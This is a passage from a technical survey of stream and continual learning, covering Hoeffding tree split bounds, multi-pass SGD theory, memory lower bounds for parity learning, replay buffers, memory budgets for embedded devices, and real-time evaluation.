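Suppose a leaf has received loan applications, half of them from people who later defaulted. The learner measures uncertainty about the class with the *entropy*, $-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$, where $p_c$ is the share of class $c$. Here the two classes are equally common, so the entropy is 1 bit. The *information gain* of a question is the average drop in entropy after sorting the applications by their answers. If asking about employment has a gain of 0.30 in the examples so far and asking about home ownership has a gain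 of 0.18, the tree should split on employment only when the difference of 0.12 is unlikely to be due to chance.

Domingos and Hulten used Hoeffding's inequality to decide. Its one-sided form, for values with range $R$, limits the chance of overestimating by $\varepsilon$ or more to $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/R^2}$. If we set this equal to an acceptable failure probability $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$, we get

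$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{R^2\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The learner splits when the best question scores more than $\varepsilon$ above the second best. With $R = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-7}$, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 16.12, so $\varepsilon$ is $\sqrt{16.12/400} \approx 0.20$ after 200 examples and $\sqrt{16.12/10{,}000} \approx 0.04$ after 5,000. A difference of 0.12 is enough once the leaf has received 560 examples. The number of examples needed grows with $\ln(1/\delta)$, so reducing the failure probability $\delta$ from one in a thousand to one in ten million requires only about 2.3 times as many.

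If two questions are equally good, the difference between them may never exceed the margin. The learner therefore also splits when the margin falls below a set threshold, because the choice then hardly matters. With a threshold of 0.05, this happens after 3,224 examples.

The guarantee compares the tree with the one a batch learner would build by the same greedy rule from unlimited data. Let $p$ be the probability that an example reaching any given level of the tree stops there, in a leaf. The example passes the first level with a chance of at most $\delta$ of meeting a wrong question, reaches the next level with probability $1-p$, and so on. The expected chance that it takes a different path through the two trees is therefore at most

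$$\delta + \delta(1-p) + \delta(1-p)^2 + \dots = \frac{\delta}{p}$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $\delta = 10^{-7}$, one example in a million is expected to take a different path. The result requires an endless iid stream, and it guarantees only that the tree will be close to what the greedy batch method would produce, which may not be a good tree.

A single-pass learner needs more examples than a batch learner. A batch learner reuses the same examples at every level of the tree, while a new leaf in a Hoeffding tree starts with empty counts. In a balanced tree with ten levels of questions, where each question requires 560 examples, a batch learner needs about 287,000 examples and the streaming learner about 573,000. This factor of two matters little on an endless stream, but a tree that keeps growing needs more and more memory.

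Later researchers objected that Hoeffding's inequality does not strictly apply here, because it covers averages of independent observations and information gain is not an average. For example, after two tosses of a fair coin, the measured entropy is 0 if the tosses agree and 1 if they differ. The expected value is therefore 0.5, but the coin's true entropy is 1. A valid proof must account for this bias and for how much one example can change the result. McDiarmid's inequality, which covers functions other than averages, gives a margin of about 0.55 for the entropy of two classes after 5,000 examples, compared with 0.04 from the original formula. The difference between two gains also ranges from $-1$ to 1, so even the original formula should use a range of 2. The split rule is therefore better understood as a sensible heuristic than as a proven limit on errors.

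### When repeated passes help

Convex theory suggests that one pass of gradient descent is enough, but practitioners nearly always make several and get better results. *Statistical Optimality of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Hard Learning Problems* (Pillaud-Vivien, Rudi and Bach, 2018) explains part of this discrepancy for linear regression. The $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate is the best possible for convex problems as a whole, but some classes of problems allow a faster rate, which one pass may not achieve.

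In their theory, two quantities, $\alpha$ and $r$, determine how hard a problem is. The variance of the inputs along their $m$-th most variable direction falls roughly as $m^{-\alpha}$, and $r$ is larger when the correct answer depends mostly on directions in which the inputs vary a lot. Gradient descent learns slowly in directions with little variation because the gradients are small. If the answer depends heavily on such directions, $n$ steps are too few to learn it.

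A curve with a sudden jump is a typical hard case when the features are smooth waves. The learner needs many high-frequency waves to reproduce the jump, but those waves have small amplitudes in the features, so their weights grow slowly.

One pass is optimal when $r \geq (\alpha-1)/2\alpha$. For smaller $r$, the known guarantee for one pass is an excess error of order $n^{-2r}$, while several passes can achieve $n^{-2r\alpha/(2r\alpha+1)}$ under some further conditions. In one case that Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues simulated, $\alpha = 3$ and $r = 1/6$, these rates are $n^{-1/3}$ for one pass and $n^{-1/2}$ for several. With 1,000 examples and ignoring constants, the errors are 0.10 and 0.03, and reaching the smaller error requires about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$ passes. In simulations with 100 to 1,000 examples, the best number of steps grew almost exactly as the formula predicts.

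Linear regression on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, was also hard by this criterion. Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues estimated $r$ at 0.18, just below the threshold of about 0.2. The formula implies that the number of passes grows only as about $n^{0.05}$.

These results concern learners that make one update per example, using little computation. Solving the regularised regression problem exactly reaches the same optimal rate in the cases where the theory establishes one. With finitely many features, the exact solution can be computed from the two running sums, but this requires storing on the order of $d^2$ numbers instead of $d$. The apparent loss from seeing each example only once therefore comes from doing too little with each example.

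In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) compare repeated passes with fresh data. If $K$ passes over $N$ examples give the same error as one pass over $E \times N$ fresh examples, then $E$ is the *effective reuse rate*. For linear regression in which every direction has a reasonable amount of variation, they prove that $E$ is close to $K$ when $K$ is much smaller than $\log N$. When $K$ is much larger than $\log N$, $E$ levels off at a multiple of $\log N$, and further passes have almost no benefit. In their language-model experiments, larger datasets could also be usefully repeated more times.

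The logarithm appears because they use a constant step size within each run. If the step size shrinks suitably over time, one pass comes within a constant factor of the best possible error, so repetition can help by at most a constant factor, as Yan and colleagues note. That constant can be large when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others.

### A problem that requires memory

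Parity learning shows how much a learner can lose by having little memory. The problem can be pictured as a lamp connected to an unknown subset of $n$ switches. The lamp is on when an odd number of the connected switches are up. At each step, someone sets all the switches at random, and the learner sees their positions and whether the lamp is on. The learner has to find out which switches are connected.

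Suppose there are three switches, and the first and third are connected. Writing 1 for up, on or connected, the learner might see:

| Switches | Lamp | Equation, counting only odd or even |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | $x_2 + x_3 = 1$ |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 = 0$ |

The top and bottom rows differ only in the third switch, and the lamp changed, so $x_3 = 1$. The middle row then gives $x_2 = 0$, and the top row gives $x_1 = 1$. A learner that stores its equations can solve larger versions the same way, by *Gaussian elimination*. For $n$ switches, this requires about $n+1$ examples and $(n+1)^2$ bits of memory, according to *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017). For 1,000 switches, that is about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes.

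Alternatively, the learner can guess by storing one candidate answer in about $n$ bits, testing it on new examples, and moving to the next candidate when it fails. This takes very little memory, but there are $2^n$ candidates, which is more than $10^{300}$ for 1,000 switches.

Raz (2016) proved in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* that any learner with less than $n^2/25$ bits of memory needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with $n$. Gaussian elimination can be made to work with about $n^2/4$ bits, so the point at which the problem becomes easy lies somewhere between these figures. With 1,000 switches, these are 40,000 and 250,000 bits, but the theorem doesn't give the rate of exponential growth, so it guarantees nothing for a particular $n$.

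Summaries are not enough for the learner because a single equation gives no information about any one switch. Half of the possible answers in which the first switch is connected fit the equation, and so do half of those in which it is not. The learner has to combine equations to find out which switches are connected, so it must store many of them until it has enough. The examples in Raz's problem are iid and noise-free, and the learner can have as many as it likes, so neither their order nor a shortage of them causes the difficulty.

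A few extra passes don't help either. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) extends the trade-off to any fixed number of passes over the same examples. Parity learning is limited by memory size, and a learner with enough memory needs only one pass.

For more ordinary problems, the proven penalties for limited memory are usually much smaller. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023), a survey, describes linear regression as the continuous counterpart of parity learning. In one nearly noise-free version with $d$ features, a learner with about $d^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits can find the weights to within $\varepsilon$ from $d$ examples. With $d^2/4$ bits or fewer, it needs at least a constant multiple of $d \log\log(1/\varepsilon)$ examples. This lower bound grows very slowly compared with an exponential one, but the true number may be higher. Dagan, Kur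 and Shamir (2019) show in *Space lower bounds for linear prediction in the streaming model* that finding an approximate linear separator can also require memory quadratic in the number of features. Gradient descent, which stores only $d$ weights, still works on easier versions of such problems.

Even for a running mean, computing the answer can take more memory than storing it, if we count bits instead of numbers. Wu, Wang and Deng (2026) examine this for noisy observations with $d$ features in *The Cost of Working Memory in Streaming Mean Estimation*. Storing an answer of a fixed, fairly high accuracy takes a number of bits proportional to $d$, but computing it from about as few examples as an unrestricted learner would need takes a number proportional to $d\log d$. The extra bits hold evidence too fine to matter in the answer but needed to improve it.

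With a single feature, this extra requirement disappears. Estimating a proportion to within $1/M$ takes about $M^2$ yes-or-no observations, and keeping an exact count would take about $M^2$ memory states. Wu and colleagues' learner needs only a number of states proportional to $M$, because it stores only the remainder when the count is divided by a number proportional to $M$. It works in rounds, each determining one more part of the answer.

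Researchers have now proved trade-offs of this kind for many other problems. *A Unified Approach to Memory-Sample Tradeoffs for Detecting Planted Structures* (2026) proves the first such trade-offs for sparse principal component analysis, in which the learner looks for a direction of unusual variation that involves only a few features. Its lower bounds hold for learners that make several passes.

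### Tasks that arrive in sequence

In parity learning, the examples come from the same distribution throughout the stream. Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022) study the effect of order in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*. Their learner meets $k$ tasks one after another and can draw as many examples as it wants from the current task, but its error at the end must be at most $\varepsilon$ on every task. A single rule fits all the tasks, so they never contradict each other.

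Chen and colleagues prove that in the worst case the learner needs memory proportional to $kdb/\varepsilon$ bits, where $k$ is the number of tasks, $d$ measures the complexity of the possible rules, and $b$ is the size of one example. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, memory must grow in proportion to the number of tasks, so the learner saves no memory by handling them together, even though one rule covers them all.

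A simplified version of their proof can be explained with locked buildings. In each of the first $k$ tasks, the learner visits one building and sees a badge that opens each of its doors. In the last task, it finds out that only one building has working locks, that all the others admit everyone, and that half of the other badges fail at each door of the locked building. At the end, the learner must tell the good badges from the bad ones. During the visits, it could not know which building would matter, so it must either have remembered the badges for all of them or memorise a very long list of the badges that fail.

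A second pass makes this problem easy because the learner already knows which building is locked and can record only that building's badges. More generally, Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that makes $c$ passes over the tasks and needs about $(k/\varepsilon)^{2/c} \times db$ bits, apart from logarithmic factors. With 1,000 tasks and an error of 10%, $k/\varepsilon$ is 10,000, so the multiplier of $db$ is 100 with four passes and 10 with eight, compared with a one-pass requirement proportional to 10,000. Extra passes help here because the learner didn't know at first which data to keep, whereas parity learning has no irrelevant data to leave out.

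Chen and colleagues' lower bound shows that some families of rules need this much memory. They take it as a strong sign that continual learning is intractable in general, but they designed their family of rules so that earlier tasks give no clue about which details will matter. Photographs of cups and photographs of plates share edges, textures and lighting, so a learner may well be able to handle both with less than twice the memory needed for one.

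Theoretical results on replay are less decisive. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning* (2025) bounds the gap between training error and true error by an expression with a factor of $1/\sqrt{m+n}$, where $m$ is the number of stored examples and $n$ the number from the current task. With 1,000 current examples, increasing the buffer from zero to 3,000 halves this factor. But the bound also depends on how much information the weights contain about the data, which can grow with the buffer and can be infinite for a deterministic learner.

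### Deep networks on ordered streams

The guarantees for gradient descent do not cover a deep network trained on a sorted stream. The loss isn't convex, so the average loss along the stream may not be close to the best possible. The examples also aren't iid, so even a low average loss would not guarantee good predictions on a shuffled test set.

With shuffled data, the average loss along the stream is a valid estimate of the loss on new data, but it may be high, as it must have been for Hu and colleagues' network in its single pass over ImageNet without replay. A plausible reason, suggested by the theory of hard regression problems, is that one pass contains too few steps. The large gains from replay fit this explanation, but nobody has proved that it holds for a network with millions of weights.

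Networks can learn faster from repeated examples than from new ones. *Less Data, Faster Training* (2026) tests this on sparse parity learning, with 20 binary inputs, six of which determine the label. Small networks that trained repeatedly on 16,384 examples converged in 1,500 steps, and throughout training, networks with smaller datasets were ahead of those with larger ones. The convex theory cannot explain this result, because it treats a new example as at least as useful as a repeated one.

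The memory bounds don't explain catastrophic forgetting either. A network that forgets the early digits when trained on two digits at a time can learn all ten from shuffled data, so its weights have enough capacity to store what it forgot.

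## What does a memory limit demand, and what may a learner store?

The usual single-pass rule forbids very little on its own, because a robot could save every image it sees and retrain on the whole collection after each new one. Read and Žliobaitė avoid this by banning buffers of past data, but the ban is hard to apply consistently. A nearest-neighbour classifier's model is its buffer of stored examples. Streaming linear discriminant analysis (SLDA) keeps only averages, but after the first image of a class, that class's average is an exact copy of the image's features. REMIND stores compressed items that are somewhere between copies and summaries.

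It is more practical to let learners store what they like and to count the bytes. A streaming test can then allow replay if the buffer counts towards a fixed memory limit and the extra training counts towards a time limit.

### No buffer, a small buffer or everything

Hayes, Cahill and Kanan compared the options in 2018. A pretrained network turned each image into 2,048 numbers, and a small network learned to classify these. They tested the small network with no buffer, with full rehearsal (replaying every earlier image at every step), and with six kinds of limited buffer, each with room for $b$ items per class.

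One of the six, ExStream, stores *clusters*, which are averages of similar examples. Each cluster has a position $w$ and a count $c$ of the examples it represents. When the buffer for a class is full and a new example arrives, ExStream finds the two closest clusters, $i$ and $j$, and merges them:

$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{c_i w_i + c_j w_j}{c_i + c_j}, \qquad c_i \leftarrow c_i + c_j$$

The new example then takes the free place, with a count of 1.

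Suppose the buffer for cups has room for three clusters and each image has only two features. The buffer holds (2, 4) with a count of 3, (4, 4) with a count of 1, and (9, 1) with a count of 2. A new cup arrives at (8, 6). The two closest clusters are (2, 4) and (4, 4), which are 2 apart, so they merge into

$$\left(\frac{3 \times 2 + 1 \times 4}{4},\ \frac{3 \times 4 + 1 \times 4}{4}\right) = (2.5,\ 4)$$

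with a count of 4. The buffer now holds (2.5, 4), (9, 1) and (8, 6). If we weight these by their counts, their average is exactly the average of all seven cups so far, so merging loses detail but never shifts the centre of the class.

Online k-means, a rival method, would instead have merged the new cup with its nearest cluster, (4, 4), into (6, 5), which resembles neither. Hayes and her co-workers think storing the new example unaltered is a particular advantage of ExStream.

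To compare methods without choosing one buffer size, they averaged Omega-all over all the sizes they tried:

$$\mu_{total} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{B}} \Omega_b$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of memory sizes and $\Omega_b$ is the Omega-all score when the learner can store $b$ items per class. For the object videos in iCub World 1.0 and CORe50, the sizes were the powers of two from 2 to 256. For CUB-200, which has 200 bird species and about 30 training photographs of each, they ranged from 2 to 16.

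| | Shuffled | By class | By object | By object within class | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No buffer | 0.486 | 0.223 | 0.184 | 0.324 | 0.314 |
| Queue | 0.874 | 0.776 | 0.861 | 0.705 | 0.808 |
| Reservoir sampling | 0.816 | 0.801 | 0.912 | 0.851 | 0.838 |
| Online k-means | 0.858 | 0.884 | 0.935 | 0.904 | 0.890 |
| ExStream | 0.898 | 0.870 | 0.970 | 0.926 | 0.909 |
| Full rehearsal | 0.971 | 0.987 | 1.020 | 1.006 | 0.992 |

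The results on bird images count only towards the first two orders and the overall score, so the columns are not directly comparable. Full rehearsal nearly matched offline training in every order. ExStream closed 88% of the gap between no buffer and full rehearsal, although online k-means did slightly better than ExStream when the images were sorted by class.

The bird results also show that replay does more than prevent forgetting. Without a buffer, the network scored 0.034 even in shuffled order, where no species is absent for long. It scored low because it had too little practice. On the same stream, ExStream scored 0.789 and full rehearsal scored 0.951.

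An average over buffer sizes gives a buffer of two items the same weight as one of 256. At four bytes per number, an item takes about 8 KB, so the iCub buffers ranged from 0.16 MB to 21 MB. The whole training set is 49 MB, so the largest buffer could hold over 40% of it. All the methods did well with large buffers and differed more with small ones.

These limits also apply per class, so total memory grows with each new class. Hayes and her co-workers acknowledge this and propose a single buffer shared by all classes, a design REMIND later used.

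Smaller buffers save computation too. Over the 6,000 iCub images, full rehearsal makes about 18 million updates, while ExStream with 16 items per class makes fewer than a million.

### What has to be counted

Kirkby (2007), in *Improving Hoeffding Trees*, argues that a test should fix memory and then measure accuracy and time. A slow program may still be useful, but one that needs more memory than the machine has will stop working. Running time also depends heavily on the processor, while a memory limit means the same on any machine. Most of the earlier papers on stream classification that Kirkby surveyed did not mention a memory limit.

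Kirkby proposed three limits, each modelled on a class of device: 100 KB for a sensor, 32 MB for a handheld computer and 400 MB for a server. The ranking of methods depended on the limit. Combining several trees was worthwhile only with enough memory. Under a limit, storing cruder summaries of numeric attributes often improved overall accuracy, because the accuracy lost at each leaf was less than the accuracy gained elsewhere in the tree.

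A neural network's weights are only part of the memory it needs. A network with a million weights takes 4 MB at four bytes each. Training it with Adam, a common optimiser, requires two running averages per weight, which add 8 MB, and the gradients take another 4 MB. The total is 16 MB before the learner stores any examples. Each update also needs temporary memory for the signals inside the network, which grows with the number of images in the mini-batch.

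Continual-learning papers have usually counted stored images and ignored the rest. Li and colleagues correct much of this in LibContinual by converting stored images, features, copies of old networks, added parameters and prompts (short learned inputs that steer a frozen network) into megabytes. On CIFAR10, iCaRL's accuracy rose from about 35% with 4 MB to 91.4% with 100 MB. However, 100 MB is enough for some 32,000 of the dataset's 50,000 training images as raw pixels, so a learner with that budget hardly needs a stream. (iCaRL reached only 43% in their single-pass test, so these runs evidently allowed repeated training.)

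With pretrained networks, extra memory helped much less. RanPAC improved from 88.3% to 89.6% on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, when its extra memory grew from 16 MB to 439 MB. But the budget excludes the pretrained network. RanPAC's has about 86 million weights, which take up about 344 MB, and a phone running the method would have to store them too.

*Fast Perceptron Decision Tree Learning from Evolving Data Streams* (Bifet, Holmes and colleagues, 2010) combined memory and time in one measure, the *RAM-Hour*. One RAM-Hour is one gigabyte of memory in use for one hour, a unit taken from a cloud company's price list. A learner that occupies 2 GB for three hours uses 6 RAM-Hours, and one that occupies 0.5 GB for ten hours uses 5.

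In the paper's tests, a perceptron (a simple linear classifier) averaged 69.0% accuracy and a Hoeffding tree 73.3%, but the tree used about 300 times as many RAM-Hours. A more elaborate tree, with extra classifiers in its leaves, reached 83.7% and used two and a half times as many RAM-Hours as the plain one. Only the ratios of RAM-Hours are safe to use, because the totals can't be right. The paper reports a total of 37 RAM-Hours for the plain tree, but according to the same table its runs took about two minutes altogether, on a machine with 2 GB of memory, so it could not have used even one RAM-Hour.

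RAM-Hours measure what a learner would cost to run on a rented server. They are a poor guide for a device with fixed memory, because a machine with 1 GB cannot run a learner that needs 2 GB, however quickly that learner would finish.

### The 2026 benchmark

Buschjäger, Gunasekara and Gomes returned to fixed limits in *Towards Stream Learning on Embedded Systems* (August 2026). They targeted microcontrollers, the small chips in wearables and industrial sensors. An Arduino Uno or Mega has 1 to 8 KB of memory, and a Raspberry Pi Pico 2 has about half a megabyte. The operating software needs part of that memory.

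All seven learners tested were based on decision trees. The *Hoeffding tree* only adds splits. *EFDT* splits earlier and can revise its choices later, *HAT* replaces branches that have become inaccurate, and *PLASTIC* restructures its tree. *ARF* and *SRP* are ensembles that replace individual trees after drift. *Shrubs* is an ensemble of small trees with a strict limit on its size.

Six of the 13 streams were synthetic, with 10 million examples each. The other seven contained real or simulated measurements, such as electricity prices, flight delays and particle collisions, and had between 14,000 and 11 million examples. The seven memory budgets doubled from 128 KiB to 8,192 KiB (a KiB is 1,024 bytes). For each method and budget, the researchers drew up to 20 random configurations and ran each with three seeds. Of 6,463 runs, 354 failed, all with ARF or SRP.

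They scored accuracy prequentially. If a learner outgrew its budget, they stopped training it but let it keep predicting. They ranked each method by its most accurate configuration that stayed within the budget for the whole stream, and gave a method zero if no configuration did. Because they chose these configurations after seeing the results, the ranking reflects the best each method could do with lucky settings.

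To measure growth, they took each method's most accurate version without a memory limit and compared its size after 10% of the stream with its size at the end. They measured slowdown by comparing the time per example early and late in the stream. The table shows medians, and its last column shows when these versions would have exceeded 128 KiB.

| | Growth | Slowdown | Exceeds 128 KiB |
|---|---|---|---|
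| Hoeffding tree | 7.37× | 1.42× | Early |
| EFDT | 5.87× | 1.16× | Early |
| HAT | 1.59× | About 1× | Early |
| SRP | 1.05× | About 1× | Almost always at the start |
| ARF | 1.04× | About 1× | Almost always at the start |
| PLASTIC | None | About 1× | Never |
| Shrubs | None | About 1× | Never |

Learners failed in two ways. ARF and SRP hardly grew, but they were too large from the start because they maintain many trees and drift detectors. The Hoeffding tree and EFDT started small and kept growing. The Hoeffding tree had a growth factor of 7.37, not far from the 10 that would mean growth in exact proportion to the stream, and the tree at least doubled in size on all 13 streams. A test on a few thousand examples would not reveal this growth.

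Buschjäger and colleagues measured growth without a memory limit, so the tree kept whatever it had built. Their result doesn't necessarily contradict Domingos and Hulten, who described their tree builder as using constant memory and constant time per example. Domingos and Hulten's version could stop collecting statistics in its least promising leaves when memory ran out. With a memory limit, the right settings can keep the tree small enough to do well.

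The ranking changed with the memory budget. At 128 KiB, PLASTIC and Shrubs led, and no configuration of ARF or SRP fitted. Below 1 MB, Shrubs, the Hoeffding tree and EFDT were generally best. With larger budgets, ARF and SRP led, and Shrubs came third. A researcher who tests only on a server would therefore recommend ARF and SRP, which cannot run on the smallest devices. Kirkby's results on combining trees had suggested much the same 19 years earlier.

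The comparison between Shrubs and the other six learners is less certain than the other comparisons. Shrubs runs in C++ and adds up the sizes of its own data structures, while the others run in Java, where a tool measures every object in memory. Buschjäger and colleagues warn against comparing the byte counts directly. The growth factors are more reliable, since each compares a learner with itself. Buschjäger and colleagues also didn't run anything on a microcontroller. Buschjäger helped create Shrubs, and Gomes helped create ARF, SRP and PLASTIC.

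### Keeping a learner within its budget

None of the three main software frameworks for stream learning has a common way to set a memory budget, check it and report when a learner exceeds it. Buschjäger and colleagues propose adding this to the test-then-train loop. After the researcher sets a budget $B$, the loop runs as follows for each example:

1. The learner predicts the label, and the evaluator records the loss.
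2. The learner reports its current memory use, $\hat{b}$.
3. If $\hat{b}$ is greater than $B$, the evaluator records a failure and the learner has to shrink. It doesn't train on this example.
4. Otherwise, the learner trains on the example.

A learner in this loop can still exceed its budget briefly, because the evaluator checks memory before training. If an update makes the model too large, the evaluator detects this only when the next example arrives. On a chip with no spare memory, the program might have crashed by then. A strict version of the loop would have to reserve the memory before each update.

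Shrinking a model also takes time. *Mondrian Forest for Data Stream Classification Under Memory Constraints* (2022) studied ensembles of randomly split trees that are trimmed when memory is short. With 50 trees and 2 GB of memory, a run took 9 seconds without trimming and 442 seconds with it. Cutting the memory from 2 GB to 600 KB strongly affected prediction quality. On drifting streams, though, trimmed forests with up to about 10 MB did better than the standard 2 GB forest, plausibly because trimming removes branches that drift has made obsolete. With more memory, this advantage disappeared because the trees grew too fast for the trimming to keep up.

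### Small networks on small devices

Decision trees are a poor choice for photographs, so a learner that handles them on a phone or headset usually has to include a neural network. In *Online Continual Learning for Embedded Devices*, Hayes and Kanan (2022) froze five image networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a classifier on top of each, one image at a time.

The study compared seven classifiers. Three were SLDA, plain fine-tuning of a single layer, and replay with 50 stored items in each update. Of the other four, the *perceptron* changes its weights only after a mistake. *Nearest class mean* keeps one average per class and picks the closest. *Streaming one-vs-rest* also compares the image with the average of all other classes. *Naive Bayes* keeps the class averages and a variance for each feature in each class.

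The table gives final accuracy, averaged over the five networks. OpenLORIS consists of videos of household objects in 40 classes, filmed by robots and shown one object at a time. In the "one video" column, the learner saw a single video per class. Places-365 contains 1.8 million photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The last column gives how many numbers, in millions, are stored for the smallest network and its classifier on OpenLORIS.

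| | OpenLORIS, all videos | OpenLORIS, one video | Places-365, shuffled | Places-365, by class | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 89.8% | 12.3% | 44.0% | 2.9% | 0.95 |
| Perceptron | 86.9% | 18.0% | 32.2% | 0.9% | 0.95 |
| Naive Bayes | 48.4% | 28.8% | 12.7% | 12.7% | 1.00 |
| One-vs-rest | 53.2% | 34.3% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0.95 |
| Nearest class mean | 80.8% | 48.2% | 33.9% | 33.9% | 0.95 |
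| Replay, 2 per class | 93.7% | 43.9% | 43.4% | 20.7% | 1.00 |
| Replay, 20 per class | 95.2% | 48.8% | 44.1% | 32.3% | 1.41 |
| SLDA | 97.3% | 45.5% | 39.3% | 39.3% | 1.28 |

On shuffled scenes, fine-tuning without a buffer did about as well as replay. When the scenes were sorted by class, fine-tuning's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.9%. Replay reached 20.7% with two stored items per class and 32.3% with 20. SLDA did better still without storing any images.

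Whether SLDA or replay needs less memory depends on the number of features and classes. With $d$ features and $k$ classes, SLDA's shared estimate of how the features vary together takes $d^2$ numbers, and a replay buffer with 20 items per class takes $20kd$. With 576 features and 40 classes, as in the last column, SLDA needs about 332,000 numbers and replay needs about 461,000. With 1,280 features and 40 classes, SLDA needs 1.6 million and replay needs 1.0 million. Increasing the number of classes to 365 raises replay's total to 9.3 million, while SLDA's stays at 1.6 million.

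Memory use depended more on the network than on the classifier. With SLDA as the classifier, the smallest network, MobileNet-v3 Small, reached 95.6% on the full OpenLORIS stream and stored 1.28 million numbers. ResNet-18, the usual choice in continual-learning papers, reached 95.0% and stored 11.5 million. Even the smaller system takes about 5 MB at four bytes per number, too much for most of the microcontrollers in the 2026 survey.

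The counts are also slightly too low for fine-tuning and replay. Both used an optimiser with momentum, which stores an extra number for every weight it trains, but the counts leave those numbers out. Fine-tuning's total is the same as that of nearest class mean, which has no optimiser. The difference is small here because only the last layer is trained. If the whole network were trained, including momentum would nearly double the total.

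To combine accuracy, memory and time, Hayes and Kanan used a version of an existing measure called *NetScore*:

$$\Omega = 20 \ln\left(\frac{a^2}{p^{0.25}\,c^{0.25}}\right)$$

Here $a$ is the accuracy in per cent, $p$ is the number of stored numbers and $c$ is the running time in seconds. Nearest class mean had the best average score, 43.8, followed by replay with 20 items per class at 43.2 and SLDA at 40.4. The exponents are a matter of choice, and with these, halving the memory raises the score as much as multiplying the accuracy by 1.09, for example from 44% to 48%. The measure has no cut-off, so a learner that is too big for the device still gets a score.

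### Is storage the wrong thing to limit?

Prabhu, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint*, argue that researchers should limit computation instead of storage and let learners store everything. By their figures, storing the 39 million photographs of CLOC, a dataset for guessing where a picture was taken, cost about $83 at 2017 prices, while training a replay network on the same stream cost more than $2,000.

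Their method is a fast version of the nearest-neighbour learner. A frozen network, followed by a small layer trained in advance, turns each photograph into 256 numbers. The system finds the most similar stored photographs, predicts the label that most of them have, and then stores the new photograph's numbers with the correct label. The search follows an index that links each item to similar ones, which reduces 30 million comparisons to a few hundred. The time per search grows only with the logarithm of the number of stored items.

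Prabhu and colleagues compared their method with replay and several variants, which could draw on every past photograph but make only one gradient update per group of 64 or 128 new ones. Their method's online accuracy was 5 percentage points higher than the best competitor's on CLOC and 35 points higher on a dataset of 580,000 photographs of landmarks. When tested on held-out photographs after the stream, the method led by about 20 points on both datasets.

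The nearest-neighbour learner's lead in online accuracy may come partly from the set-up, because it updated after each photograph, while its competitors predicted a whole group before they could learn from any of them. This doesn't explain the difference on held-out photographs. The pretrained features alone don't explain it either, because other classifiers that used the same 256 numbers also did worse, and on CLOC they fell to chance level.

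The experiment supports the claim about computation in another way. Earlier tests had given the replay methods a buffer of 40,000 photographs. Removing that limit hardly changed their results, presumably because a learner that can afford only one update at a time cannot make much use of millions of stored images. (How fast the stream arrives then matters as much as how much the learner can store.)

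Prabhu and colleagues describe a server that learns from video at 30 frames per second. They calculate that it could keep up for 71 years, adding 900 GB a year at an annual cost of about $20. However, this price is for storage, and a fast search needs the data in main memory. The features for CLOC alone take up 40 GB, not counting the links. The quoted price is typical of hard disks, which need several milliseconds to fetch an item from a random position. A search that needed a few hundred such reads would take a second or more, which is too slow when a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds.

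The proposal fails much earlier on a microcontroller. Each photograph is stored as 256 numbers of four bytes each, or 1 KB, so eight photographs would fill the 8 KB of memory on the largest Arduino in the 2026 survey, even with no program running. The method suits a company with servers, and Prabhu and colleagues present it for applications where computing costs more than storage.

Privacy is the other common reason for a limit. Li and colleagues note that regulations often prohibit keeping users' raw data for long, and they consider storing features less risky than storing images. Prabhu and colleagues reply that deleting the data doesn't guarantee privacy, because neural networks memorise some of what they train on. They suggest that privacy-preserving feature extractors could help.

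Their reply shows that a learner without a buffer can still leak personal data. But storing everything gives a thief more to take, and a law against keeping the data would still apply. A store does make deletion easier. If a user asks a company to delete a photograph, a nearest-neighbour learner can remove it, and it immediately stops influencing predictions, provided the feature extractor never trained on it. A network that has learned from the photograph may need retraining.

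## What happens when the stream does not wait for training to finish?

In the test-then-train loop, the next example arrives only after the learner has finished training on the current one. A learner that needs a millisecond per update and one that needs an hour both train on every example, and their scores don't reflect the difference in speed. Real data keep arriving while the slower learner trains, so it has to skip some examples or fall further behind.

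*Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that checks tweets for misinformation while users upload 350,000 a minute. If the model takes ten minutes to train on one minute's tweets, more than three million new ones arrive before it is ready. Twitter can't delay them, so the old version of the model has to classify them all.

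### A stream with a fixed speed

Ghunaim and colleagues designed a test in which the stream has its own speed. They define a method's *relative complexity*, $k$, as the number of stream steps it needs to complete one update. At every step:

1. A group of new images arrives.
2. The latest finished version of the model predicts their labels.
3. The true labels arrive.
4. The evaluator scores the predictions.
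5. If the learner is free, it starts training on these images, and the new weights are ready $k$ steps later. If it is still busy with an earlier update, it skips them.

With a complexity of 1, the learner finishes each update before the next images arrive, as in the ordinary loop. With a complexity of 3, it trains on every third arrival:

| Arrival | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
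| Complexity 1: model has trained up to arrival | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Complexity 3: model has trained up to arrival | – | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Complexity 3: new images | Train | Skip | Skip | Train | Skip | Skip | Train |

The slower learner trains on only a third of the data and predicts with an older model. At arrivals 4, 5 and 6, its most recent training images are three, four and five steps old, an average of four, while the faster learner's are always one step old. The model's age matters little on a stable stream but a great deal when the data change quickly.

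### Seven methods on CLOC

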